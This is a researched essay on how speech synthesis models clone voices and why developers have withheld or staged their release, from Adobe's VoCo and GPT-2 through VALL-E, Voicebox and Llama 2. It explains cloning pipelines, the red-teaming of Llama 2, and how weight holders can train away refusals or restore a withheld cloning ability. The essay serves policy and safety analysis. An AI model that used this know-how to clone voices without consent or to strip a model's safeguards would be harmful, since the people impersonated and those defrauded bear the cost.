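# Why AI developers release speech synthesis models differently from text models

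## How speech models copy voices, and what releasing a model can mean

Speech synthesis, or text-to-speech (TTS), software turns written text into spoken audio. Voice cloning means generating speech that sounds like a particular real person. Since 2016, several AI developers have withheld or restricted models that can clone voices. Over the same period, developers released text models, which are language models that mainly output text. They released these models through products, through programming interfaces, or as open weights, which are numerical model parameters that anyone can download and run.

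A single company may withhold one model and release another within weeks. On 16 June 2023, Meta presented a new speech model, Voicebox, but declined to publish the model or its code, citing the risk of misuse (*Introducing Voicebox*, 2023). On 18 July, Meta (2023) released the weights of a text model, Llama 2, and argued that open access was safer because outside developers could test the models and find their faults.

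Throughout the period, developers sold ordinary text-to-speech with preset voices, which the developer supplies and usually records with paid actors, so their caution never covered speech synthesis as a whole. By 2026, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, the major sellers rented out their voices through programming interfaces. OpenAI's Voice Engine shows the distinction most clearly, because OpenAI treated the same model differently depending on who supplied the voice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model needs a text and a 15-second sample of a speaker. OpenAI built ChatGPT's voices on it in September 2023, and in November offered it to software developers with six preset voices, each based on a 15-second recording by an actor. In March 2024, it let only a small set of outside partners supply the samples themselves.

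### From a recording to a cloned voice

Zero-shot cloning means copying a voice from a short recording, the reference sample, without further training of the model. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google system that makes the process easier to follow because the researchers trained its three networks separately. Suppose a user has ten seconds of a woman speaking and wants her voice to say "The meeting has moved to noon", which takes about two seconds.

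The recording goes first to the voice encoder. Software converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of its energy at each frequency over time, and cuts the chart into 0.8-second windows that each overlap the next by half. Ten seconds of audio yield 24 windows. The encoder turns each window into a list of 256 numbers. The average of the 24 lists, scaled to a standard length, is the voice embedding, a single list of 256 numbers that represents the speaker.

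This list captures the woman's voice and very little of what she said because of how the Google team trained the encoder. They trained it on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, with 36 million utterances from 18,000 speakers. Training pushed the encoder to produce nearly the same embedding for all of one person's recordings, whatever the words, and dissimilar embeddings for different people.

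The embedding and the new sentence then go to the generator. The sentence enters as phonemes, the units of sound that make up words, and the system attaches the embedding's 256 numbers at every step along it. The generator outputs a new spectrogram with 80 frequency bands and one column every 12.5 milliseconds, so the two-second sentence fills 160 columns. A decoder turns those columns into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. At 24,000 samples a second, the waveform contains 48,000 numbers.

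In 2018 the copied voices were recognizable but imperfect. Listeners rated how similar they sounded to the real speakers on a scale from 1 to 5. In the cleaner of the team's two sets of recordings, copies of speakers not in the training data scored 3.28. Two genuine recordings of the same person scored 4.67 in that set, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25.

Newer systems follow the same steps with different components. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a model from the French company Mistral AI that can copy a voice from as little as three seconds of speech. Its voice encoder is one half of an audio codec, a program that compresses sound and restores it. The encoder produces 12.5 frames for each second of audio. Each frame has 37 tokens, which are whole numbers from a fixed range. One token represents the content of the speech, and the other 36 represent its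 acoustic detail. The ten-second clip becomes 125 frames, or 4,625 tokens, which would fit in under three kilobytes.

These frames go into the generator, followed by the text. The generator continues the sequence with one content token for each frame of new speech, and a smaller network adds the frame's 36 acoustic tokens. The other half of the codec then turns the tokens into sound. The two-second sentence takes 25 frames. Mistral AI built the generator from Ministral 3B, one of its own text models.

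### A part that a developer can leave out

Once the encoder has converted a recording into numbers, the generator needs only those numbers, which can be stored in a file. A developer can therefore run the encoder privately on recordings of consenting speakers, then publish the generator, the decoder and the resulting voice files while withholding the encoder. Users get a working speech synthesizer with preset voices but no easy way to add other people's voices.

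Preset voices lose little or no similarity to the original speakers in this arrangement. Jia and colleagues built a comparison system that replaced the encoder with a lookup table of fixed embeddings, one for each speaker in the training data. Listeners rated how similar each system's voices were to those speakers. The lookup table scored about as well as the encoder on one set of recordings (4.17 against 4.22) and better on the other (3.70 against 3.28).

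Some developers have released speech models without the parts needed to copy a voice from a sample. The Paris laboratory Kyutai (2025) withheld the cloning part of the speech model it published that July. The public weights of Mistral AI's model lack the encoder, so a user who submits a reference sample gets an error message, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*.

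Leaving out the encoder makes cloning slower and more demanding but doesn't rule it out, because anyone who holds a generator's weights can in principle attempt to train it further on recordings of the target speaker. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared this method with using a separate encoder. Both worked from a few samples. Further training gave slightly better naturalness and similarity but took more time and memory.

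Some designs also have no part that a developer could easily remove to prevent cloning. Meta trained Voicebox to fill a gap in a recording from the speech on either side of it, so the generator itself picks up the voice from the surrounding speech. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a system in which a reference recording and its transcript precede the text to be spoken. That system uses tokens from Mimi, an audio codec that Kyutai has already published with its encoder, so a developer who released such a generator could not prevent cloning by keeping the encoder private.

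### Why text models are harder to divide

A text model has no part that corresponds to the voice encoder. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) points out that people can adapt language models to grammar correction and translation or use them for phishing and spam. The same parameters are used for all of these tasks, so deleting the ones used to write a forged message from a bank would also delete the ones used to write a real one.

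The developer of a text model can train it to refuse harmful requests. Meta had testers write hostile prompts for Llama 2 and used the results in further training. This kind of refusal depends on evidence of harm in the request, which a request for help with a poison often contains. A request to a speech model contains a sentence and a recording. The sentence might be as innocent as "Hi, it's me, I've lost my phone, ring me on this number", and neither it nor the recording shows whether the owner of the voice agreed. Solaiman warned that content filters in general may fail to separate consensual from non-consensual material. To establish consent, a developer has to ask for something beyond the recording.

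The difference is one of degree, because many harmful text requests also look innocent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of searching software for security flaws, which both attackers and defenders do, making it hard for a developer to tell them apart. The paper also notes that users of open weights can train a model's refusals away. On this evidence, a published text model is no better protected than a speech model released without its encoder, and arguably worse. Speech developers can withhold the encoder and release the rest, an option text developers lack, but this does not by itself explain why some speech developers withheld the whole model.

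### The range of release options

Solaiman described a gradient of six release levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A developer can also limit who gets access to a hosted model, an interface or a download, which is called gating. It helps to adapt the list for speech models, because what outsiders can do with one depends heavily on whether they can supply the voice to be copied.

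| Option | What outsiders get | Can they add a voice? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | At most a paper and audio samples | No | There is no access to withdraw |
| Trusted partners | Use by a few chosen organizations, under agreed rules | Yes, within the rules | Yes |
| Product with preset voices | Fixed voices inside an application | No | Yes |
| Gated programming interface | Use from their own software, after approval or a check | Yes, if the developer accepts samples | Yes, customer by customer |
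| General programming interface | Use from their own software, for anyone who signs up | Yes, if the developer accepts samples | Yes |
| Partial release | Weights without the part that enables cloning | Not directly | No, for the parts already published |
| Full open weights | Everything needed to run the model and clone voices | Yes | No |

Withdrawal works when the model stays on the developer's own machines, because the developer can then watch for misuse, limit requests, close accounts or retire the model. Withdrawal ends only future use, so recordings already generated stay in circulation. Mistral AI's *Voxtral TTS* lists the company's March 2026 speech model as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and points customers to a successor. Deprecating the model does not disable the copies of its weights on other people's computers.

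Kapoor and colleagues write that "open release of model weights is irreversible". A developer can ask a hosting site to stop further downloads but cannot recall existing copies, which users can pass on. Solaiman judged gated downloads unreliable as a technical barrier because researchers share files within their own circles, but allowed that the gate is still some obstacle. Developers can therefore easily make a release more open, but not less. The developer of a partial release can add the missing encoder a year later, but cannot then withdraw it.

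The release option also does not fully determine who can use a model. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, the decision to make a component available, from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness for the task. Solaiman observed that personal computers are unlikely to run large and powerful models, so being able to download one does not guarantee being able to use it. Speech models can be much smaller. According to *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, Mistral AI's speech model runs on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The newest model in Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*, from January 2026, has 100 million parameters, runs on an ordinary processor as fast as a person talks, and clones a voice from any sample when a user runs it locally. Publishing weights like these lets people clone voices on home computers that could not run a leading text model.

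### Staged release and marginal risk

Staged release means releasing a model in steps, with time between them to look for misuse and prepare defences. The standard example is GPT-2, a text model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals gave OpenAI time to study the smaller models before deciding about the larger ones, other researchers time to work on countermeasures, and the public time to get used to the idea that convincing text may have no human author.

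A speech developer can stage a release by audience, from partners to approved customers to everyone, or by function, from preset voices to cloning, instead of by model size. There is no standard interval between stages, and Solaiman estimated that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. The plan can also fail before that research is done. Stability AI first hosted its image model Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A long delay is hardly a staged release if nobody uses it to study misuse or build defences.

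Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Kapoor and colleagues divide its assessment into six steps. For a speech model, an assessor would first name the precise threat, such as a caller who imitates a relative and asks for money. The assessor would then establish how common that fraud is without the model, what already protects people against it, what the model adds, and how easily defences could adapt. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers checked one published analysis for each of seven kinds of misuse, including voice-cloning scams, and found six of the seven analyses incomplete.

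How much risk a voice model adds depends on what it is compared with. A good model adds a great deal if no cloning tools exist, but it may add almost nothing if a similar model is already free to download, so each open release weakens the case for withholding the next. An assessor can also compare open weights with a restricted interface, but must then ask how well the interface's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh risks against benefits or account for the downsides of withholding a model.

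*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow, partly because users can weaken a model's protections through further training. It recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a new assessment. For a speech model released without its encoder, the obvious trigger is a working method for restoring voice cloning.

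## The first withheld voices and the staged release of GPT-2, 2016 to 2019

Adobe demonstrated a voice-copying program called VoCo at its MAX conference in November 2016. A user typed new words into the transcript of a recording, and VoCo produced them in the speaker's voice. It needed about 20 minutes of that person's speech. Adobe never sold VoCo, and a common story is that the company withheld it because it was dangerous. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Has Us Asking* (2024), an article on ethics in software development, repeats this story, saying that Adobe had "good reason" not to release VoCo.

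Adobe's statements from 2016 suggest a more mundane explanation. An Adobe employee wrote on 8 November, in a thread that Herman (2016) started on Adobe's user forum, that VoCo was "still a research prototype" with no planned release in any product. A spokesperson told the BBC that it "may or may not be released as a product or product feature", according to HuffPost UK's *Adobe's 'Photoshop For Voices' Can Change The Words*. The developer was an intern, Zeyu Jin, and ITBusiness.ca's *Future Adobe products could let you put words into someone’s mouth* describes the event where VoCo was shown as the company's annual competition for new features.

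The researchers also published the method, which is hard to reconcile with a decision to keep it from forgers. *VoCo* (Jin, Mysore and colleagues, 2017) explains how the system builds a missing word by joining snippets of recorded sound. Princeton Engineering reported that the team, from Princeton University and Adobe's research division, put a preprint, a video and sample voices online before the journal article appeared. Jin told the visual effects site fxguide that the version shown on stage did not use deep learning (fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* had assumed that it did). VoCo therefore had no voice encoder of the kind that later developers would withhold.

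Eddy Borges Rey, a media theorist at the University of Stirling, was "horrified" by Adobe's VoCo and warned that lawyers and journalists would find it harder to rely on recordings. Adobe answered that watermarks could identify VoCo's output. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) objected that people might then dismiss genuine recordings because they carried no watermark. Adobe also published a blog post defending the program as a way to edit podcasts and video voiceovers. The criticism may have made a product less attractive, but Adobe did not cite misuse in either response as its reason for not selling one, so VoCo seems to have been an experiment that never shipped rather than a product withheld for safety.

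Five months later, on 24 April 2017, the Montreal start-up Lyrebird announced a programming interface that would copy a voice from a one-minute recording. Its ethics page, quoted in Neowin's *Lyrebird is launching an API to copy anyone's voice*, listed fraud, stolen identities and misled diplomats among the possible consequences. Lyrebird gave these dangers as a reason to release the technology to everyone, arguing that they would disappear once people learned that anyone can fake a recording.

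The argument has some force for recordings offered as evidence, which a court or a newspaper has time to question, but much less for a faked call to a frightened parent. A demonstration can also raise awareness without giving people the tool. Lyrebird's first public trial was narrower than its announcement. Product Hunt's *Lyrebird* (2017) lists the April interface under the words "copy anyone's voice", while Lyrebird invited users of the test version that followed in September to create their own digital voice.

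### GPT-2 in four steps

The fullest record of a release decision from these years concerns a text model. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 14 February 2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 continued any opening it was given in the same style, sometimes coherently for a page or more. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects.

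OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing. Scale mattered because a person can write a fake product review without help, but a model could produce many with little effort. OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-2 on Amazon reviews that could write new ones on request, with the star rating as one of the settings.

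In its February announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. The announcement did not describe a series of releases. In May, OpenAI adopted staged release and began sharing the larger models with selected partners. The full sequence was as follows.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public GPT-2 model | What OpenAI published with it |
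|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large collection of outputs from all four sizes, and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's output |

(OpenAI's early announcements gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller models: 117, 345 and 762 million.)

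At each step, OpenAI weighed the risk of the next model against what other people could already do. When it released the 355-million-parameter model in May, it judged that many groups could train a similar model. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, how soon others might publish a copy, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It did not quantify these factors or set a threshold, so outsiders could follow its reasoning but could not have predicted the release dates.

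Four institutions studied the models that the public could not yet download. Cornell University examined whether people believed GPT-2's text. The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism looked at how extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's output after the model was trained further on a particular kind of writing. Solaiman and colleagues combined this work in the report that OpenAI published in August and revised in November.

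### What the studies found

In an early experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The researchers wanted to imitate a disinformation campaign with a human editor, so a person picked the GPT-2 articles from a larger batch, and the 72% reflects that selection as well as the model's writing. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, it wrote that results like this had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

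Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small last increase, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. This argument from marginal risk is sound as far as it goes, because the 774-million model was already public and the largest one added little. But the 774-million model, which OpenAI had released in August, scored 0.65 points higher than the 355-million model. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can accept a large total increase in risk through a series of small ones.

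Detection went less well. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in regular use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. Existing methods reached the low to mid 90s and did worse after the model had been trained further. If a website received a million genuine posts, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of them would flag 50,000, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

By November, after nine months of staged release, OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. It considered this too low to rely on the detector alone and recommended combining it with human judgment, public education and information about a text's source, such as the account that posted it. It also found that text from larger models was harder to classify. OpenAI published the detector, which gave researchers a tool to work with, but acknowledged that forgers could use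 it to practise evading detection.

The Middlebury researchers showed that GPT-2 could be misused by training copies of it further on material from four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and generating synthetic propaganda for each. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It concluded that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The finding is better evidence about the smaller models, which anyone could download, than about the largest, which only OpenAI and its partners had. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more reliable.

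By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of Grover, their news-writing model. AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator, noting that it was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. As of August, OpenAI knew of no public language model as large as the full GPT-2.

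That changed in the autumn, when others released larger models. OpenAI could have dropped its plan, since withholding GPT-2 no longer kept models of that size out of circulation. It chose to finish the sequence to give other developers a complete example of a staged release, and it published the full model in November partly to help researchers detect its output. Release was also easier to justify because the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's and no misuse had been observed. Detection was still unsolved, but OpenAI did not treat that as sufficient reason to withhold the model.

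### The critics of February 2019

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics who worked on language processing as largely negative. They claimed that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) still described the field as split over whether withholding the model was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

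OpenAI got publicity from withholding GPT-2, but a company interested only in headlines had little need to recruit four research partners, publish results that made its own detector look inadequate, and continue the staged release until November. This follow-up work makes it less convincing to call the decision a mere stunt. It doesn't show that the original fear was proportionate, since either effective caution or a small initial danger could explain nine months without visible misuse.

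A second complaint concerned reproducibility, the ability of other scientists to check a result. One researcher, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), wanted to know how many prompts OpenAI had tried before choosing its impressive samples. The same writer noted that OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and had stated how many attempts each selected one took, which few papers did. Together with the code, these disclosures met the field's usual standard for published work. Outsiders could therefore judge the quality of the text fairly well, though they could not run new tests on the full model.

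Reproducibility also called into question why OpenAI should withhold a model that other laboratories could rebuild. OpenAI had addressed this in February, arguing that fewer organizations would be able to publish such a model at first and that the delay would give researchers time to discuss the consequences. The next six months support this argument, since several groups rebuilt the model but OpenAI knew of none that had published a full-sized one by August, though this advantage had gone by November.

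OpenAI conceded much of the harm to research. It wrote in its announcement that the methods behind GPT-2 were so central to the field that nobody could control them without slowing AI research as a whole. The small models, published outputs and partnerships reduced the harm, but researchers without a partnership still had to wait nine months to work with the full model.

OpenAI had defenders too. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the online magazine The Gradient to an appeal for the model's release, addressed the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made forgery easier without ruining public life. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never depended so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI's partners did not test this claim about social conditions. Cornell measured whether readers found an article credible,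 but not what effect a flood of such articles would have.

### Dessa and the voice of Joe Rogan

In May 2019, while OpenAI was moving to its second model, the Canadian start-up Dessa published synthetic recordings of the podcast host Joe Rogan planning a chimpanzee hockey team and wondering whether life is a simulation. Dessa's system, RealTalk, had generated the speech from typed text. Axios, which had featured a robotic-sounding synthetic Ellen DeGeneres voice the month before, found the Rogan voice "nearly true to life".

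Dessa withheld the model, its research and its data. Its announcement listed possible misuses, including spam calls, harassment, posing as an official to enter a secure building, and imitating a politician to sway an election. Futurism's *This AI That Sounds Just Like Joe Rogan Should Terrify Us All* reported that Dessa withheld the model because of these possible misuses. According to HotHardware's *Dessa Clones Joe Rogan's Voice With AI*, Dessa planned to make the public aware first and then see where the discussion led. Unlike Lyrebird, which had wanted to warn people by giving them the technology, Dessa tried to warn them by letting them hear it.

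This did attract attention. According to Dessa's later account, *We Just Created The Deepest Deepfake Yet. Here's Why* (Wevolver, 2019), more than two million people watched the video and journalists in over 20 countries covered it. By then Dessa had added a fake video of Rogan to the fake voice for a *New York Times* documentary. It still refused to share the model, code or data, and explained how its decision differed from OpenAI's. Dessa argued that tools for faking audio and video were far more dangerous than GPT-2 because someone could use them directly to cheat individuals or disrupt an election, whereas a person spreading disinformation with GPT-2 would first have to build fake news sites and find readers for them.

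This is an early version of the argument for treating voices differently from text. It is strongest for telephone fraud, where one convincing call to one person may be enough, and weaker for elections, because a fake recording of a politician also needs an audience. It also leaves out spam and phishing, which were on OpenAI's list and don't require a news site. RealTalk was a poor tool for the telephone fraud that Dessa feared. Dessa had trained it on eight hours of clean, transcribed speech, in about 4,000 one-sentence clips, and most people's relatives, unlike a podcast host, don't have that much recorded audio.

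In September, Dessa released a free detector for fake audio. Co-founder Ragavan Thurairatnam told Axios that the company felt a responsibility to offer an antidote, but acknowledged that a determined forger could train a system to fool it (*Revenge of the deepfake detectives*, 2019). Siwei Lyu, who studied deepfakes at the State University of New York at Albany, thought the code would probably help people making fakes more than people trying to catch them. OpenAI took the same risk when it released its own detector two months later. According to Dessa's *DeepFake Audio Detection Tutorial*, the company checked its detector against RealTalk's output, so the withheld model contributed something to defence.

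Both companies considered their models dangerous, and both cited possible misuse rather than harm already done. OpenAI then set a date for review, released progressively larger models, monitored what happened after each release, published its partners' measurements and completed the release. Dessa published a technical overview and a detector, but it set no date and did not say what findings would lead it to release the model or withhold it permanently. Its nearest equivalent to the Cornell survey was an online quiz in which visitors tried to tell the real Rogan from the fake. Vice's *This AI-Generated Joe Rogan Voice Sounds So Real It's Scary* reports that its writer got seven of eight right, which suggests that an attentive listener could still hear a difference, though one person's score proves little.

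The companies acted differently partly because OpenAI had smaller, weaker versions of GPT-2 to release first, whereas a weaker RealTalk would still have imitated Joe Rogan. But Dessa could have given outside researchers access, as OpenAI did, and had them measure how often the voice deceived people. Without such measurements, Dessa could not learn whether its caution was still justified.

### A student rebuilds Google's system

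Withholding RealTalk also did nothing to restrict a more flexible kind of voice cloning, because Jia and colleagues at Google had publicly described a system for it in June 2018. Their system needed only seconds of speech from a person whose voice was not in its training data. In June 2019, about six weeks after Dessa's announcement, Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège in Belgium, defended a thesis on rebuilding that system, *Real-Time Voice Cloning* (2019). Jemine also put the code online for anyone to use.

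Google's design suited a small project because one person could build and test its three separately trained networks one at a time. The voice encoder learns from noisy recordings without transcripts, which are much easier to collect than the clean, transcribed speech that Dessa needed for Rogan. Jemine also made the decoder work in real time, according to the notes published with the code, *Real Time Voice Cloning*.

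A user could try the public code on any voice with a few seconds of audio, but it was less realistic than RealTalk, since even Google's own copies were imperfect. Dessa withheld a very good imitation of one famous man, while the far more general method was free to download by the summer.

Several groups able to build text models similar to GPT-2 followed OpenAI's example and held back their largest versions, which is a large part of why the delay lasted as long as it did. In voice cloning, by contrast, a single student working from a published paper made the capability public.

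## Text models become products while voice models stay in the laboratory, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI finished publishing GPT-2 in November 2019, but it never published the weights of its next text model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through a programming interface to developers who applied for access. It gave three reasons for this choice: selling access would pay for research, few outsiders could run so large a model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it.

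OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, and a year later it opened ChatGPT, a chat program built on a successor to GPT-3, to anyone who registered. OpenAI was now gradually admitting more users to a service it could still withdraw, rather than publishing larger and larger models as it had with GPT-2.

Meta gave up that control in 2023. In February it offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of text models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, so people could get them without applying. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes that this licence also allowed commercial use.

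In the same months, Microsoft and Meta each built a system that could copy a voice from two or three seconds of speech, and neither released it.

### VALL-E, a research project without a product

Microsoft borrowed VALL-E's method from text models. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that an audio codec turns a three-second recording into 1,800 whole numbers. VALL-E continues that sequence much as GPT-3 continues a sentence, guided by the phonemes of the text to be spoken. The team trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people, while earlier systems had used 600 hours at most.

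Listeners rated VALL-E's copies of unfamiliar speakers' voices 3.81 out of 5 for similarity, compared with 4.29 for genuine recordings, and found the two about equally natural. The copies also kept the emotion and room echo of the sample, but VALL-E slurred, dropped or repeated some words.

The VALL-E paper ends with three sentences on misuse. They name the dangers of "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker", suggest that someone could build a detector, and promise that Microsoft will apply its AI principles as it develops the models further. Microsoft's project page, *VALL-E Family*, adds that a version for real-world use should include a detector and a procedure for making sure that speakers approve the use of their voices. Neither the paper nor the page gives misuse as the reason for keeping VALL-E private. TechRadar, in *Microsoft has a new text-to-speech AI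 tool to wow and annoy us*, noted that Microsoft had not shared the code and guessed, plausibly, that the company was still considering the risks.

VALL-E 2 followed in June 2024. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *VALL-E 2* that it was the first system of its kind to reach "human parity", meaning that on two standard sets of recordings its speech scored better than the genuine recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. Synthetic speech can score higher than a real recording on similarity, probably because the model imitates one particular sample, while people sound a little different each time they speak. The researchers warned that the result applied only to those two sets.

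This time Microsoft was explicit about release. Chen and colleagues called VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and wrote that Microsoft had no current plans to put it into a product or give the public more access. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* reported that Microsoft was withholding it because of potential misuse. The paper discusses misuse in the same paragraph, but Microsoft never said that this was why it withheld the model. The paper also lists possible uses in education, entertainment, journalism and translation. The press had read a similar motive into Adobe's VoCo, but the evidence is better for VALL-E 2, because Microsoft named the risks and said what safeguards a public version would need.

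Microsoft had sold a voice cloning service, Custom Neural Voice, since 2021, but only to customers it approved, who had to supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. It was much quicker to release text models. In February 2023, a month after the VALL-E paper, it began adding an OpenAI text model to its Bing search engine. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 377*, a newsletter on AI research, that VALL-E 2 was not being released "(yet)". Microsoft published the weights of a different speech model, VibeVoice, in 2025.

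### What Voicebox could do

Unlike Microsoft, Meta said it was withholding Voicebox because the model could be misused. It said it believed in sharing research but had to balance openness with responsibility, so it published audio samples and a paper.

Voicebox could do more than VALL-E because Meta had trained it to fill gaps in recordings, with the full transcript as a guide. Its training material was audiobooks, 60,000 hours of them for the English version and 50,000 hours in six languages for a second version. Le, Vyas and colleagues, in *Voicebox*, showed that filling gaps covers several tasks:

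- To clone a voice, a user places the new sentence after a sample of the speaker and treats it as the gap.
- To change what someone said, the user replaces a few words in the middle of a real recording, as with VoCo.
- To remove a barking dog, the user cuts out the spoiled stretch and has Voicebox speak it again.
- To carry a voice into another language, the user supplies, for example, an English sample and a French sentence.

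Voicebox generates a new voice when it is given no sample. This has a harmless use in training speech recognition software, which needs speech in many different voices. Software that the researchers trained only on Voicebox's speech got 3.1% of the words wrong in a test on real recordings, compared with 2.6% for software trained on real speech.

Voicebox was also a clear improvement on what people could already download. Listeners gave its copies 3.71 out of 5 for similarity, compared with 3.19 for YourTTS, a public cloning model, and 4.01 for genuine recordings. A speech recognizer misheard 1.9% of Voicebox's words and 7.7% of YourTTS's. Meta therefore had some grounds for caution if marginal risk is measured against YourTTS. The paper does not compare Voicebox with ElevenLabs, a commercial cloning service that had been open to the public since January. That comparison would have been a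 better measure of what a release would add.

Meta's researchers could not include VALL-E in their listening tests for Voicebox because Microsoft had not made it available. They took its scores from Microsoft's paper, asked the VALL-E team for another figure, and rebuilt the system to time it. Their version took 6.2 seconds to produce ten seconds of speech, while Microsoft's took ten. Meta therefore had the design but could not make a fair comparison. Meta left the next group of researchers in the same position when it published the Voicebox paper but withheld the model.

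Meta was less cautious with other speech synthesis models. In May 2023, weeks before it announced Voicebox, it published models that could speak more than 1,100 languages but did not copy a voice from a sample.

### How well the detector worked

Meta said publicly that it had built a "highly effective" classifier to distinguish real speech from speech generated by Voicebox. The preprint, *Voicebox* (2023), describes two tests. The researchers had Voicebox replace 30%, 50% or 90% of the speech sounds in each of a set of audiobook recordings. The classifier had to distinguish these clips from the original recordings in one test, and from recordings that software had converted to a spectrogram and back, without changing any words, in the other.

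| Share of speech replaced by Voicebox | Correct when compared with original recordings | Correct when compared with converted recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.9% |
| 90% | 100% | 90.7% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because a classifier could also easily tell an original recording from a converted one when nobody had altered a word in either. The researchers concluded that it was most likely picking up faint traces left by the vocoder, the software that turns a spectrogram back into sound. The classifier might therefore miss a forgery made with a different vocoder, or mistake a genuine recording for a fake if it had passed through a similar one.

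The converted recordings are a fairer test because both sides carry those traces. When Voicebox had replaced 30% of the speech, the classifier caught 68% of the altered clips and, by the paper's figures, wrongly flagged about 27% of the unaltered ones. A coin toss would be right half the time. Forgers might care most about this case, since changing a few words in a real recording can reverse its meaning. The researchers thought the low score probably came from averaging the classifier's outputs over a whole clip, most of which was genuine. Classifying each stretch separately might work better, but they did not test this.

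Meta's researchers also tested the classifier only on read speech. Phone calls contain background noise, interruptions and laughter, and the paper warns that Voicebox itself may not handle casual conversation well. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the classifier would detect a fake call from a relative. And since Meta kept Voicebox private, no Voicebox speech was circulating for a classifier to detect. The work is more useful as preparation for a possible release than as protection against the cloning tools already in use.

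### Llama 2, one month later

The Stack, a technology news site, remarked at the time that the company was withholding Voicebox despite chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI and the good reception of Meta's text model LLaMA. Meta then released its next text model, Llama 2, more openly. In addition to Meta's safety argument for openness, *Llama 2* (2023), the paper published with the model, gives a practical reason, which is that sharing the model widely would spare others from training similar ones.

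Meta had tested Llama 2 far more thoroughly for misuse. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation, tried to make it produce harmful answers. Over several rounds of testing and further training, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model. Human raters then judged the models' answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Meta published three of the four sizes it had trained and delayed the fourth, with 34 billion parameters, for lack of time to test it sufficiently.

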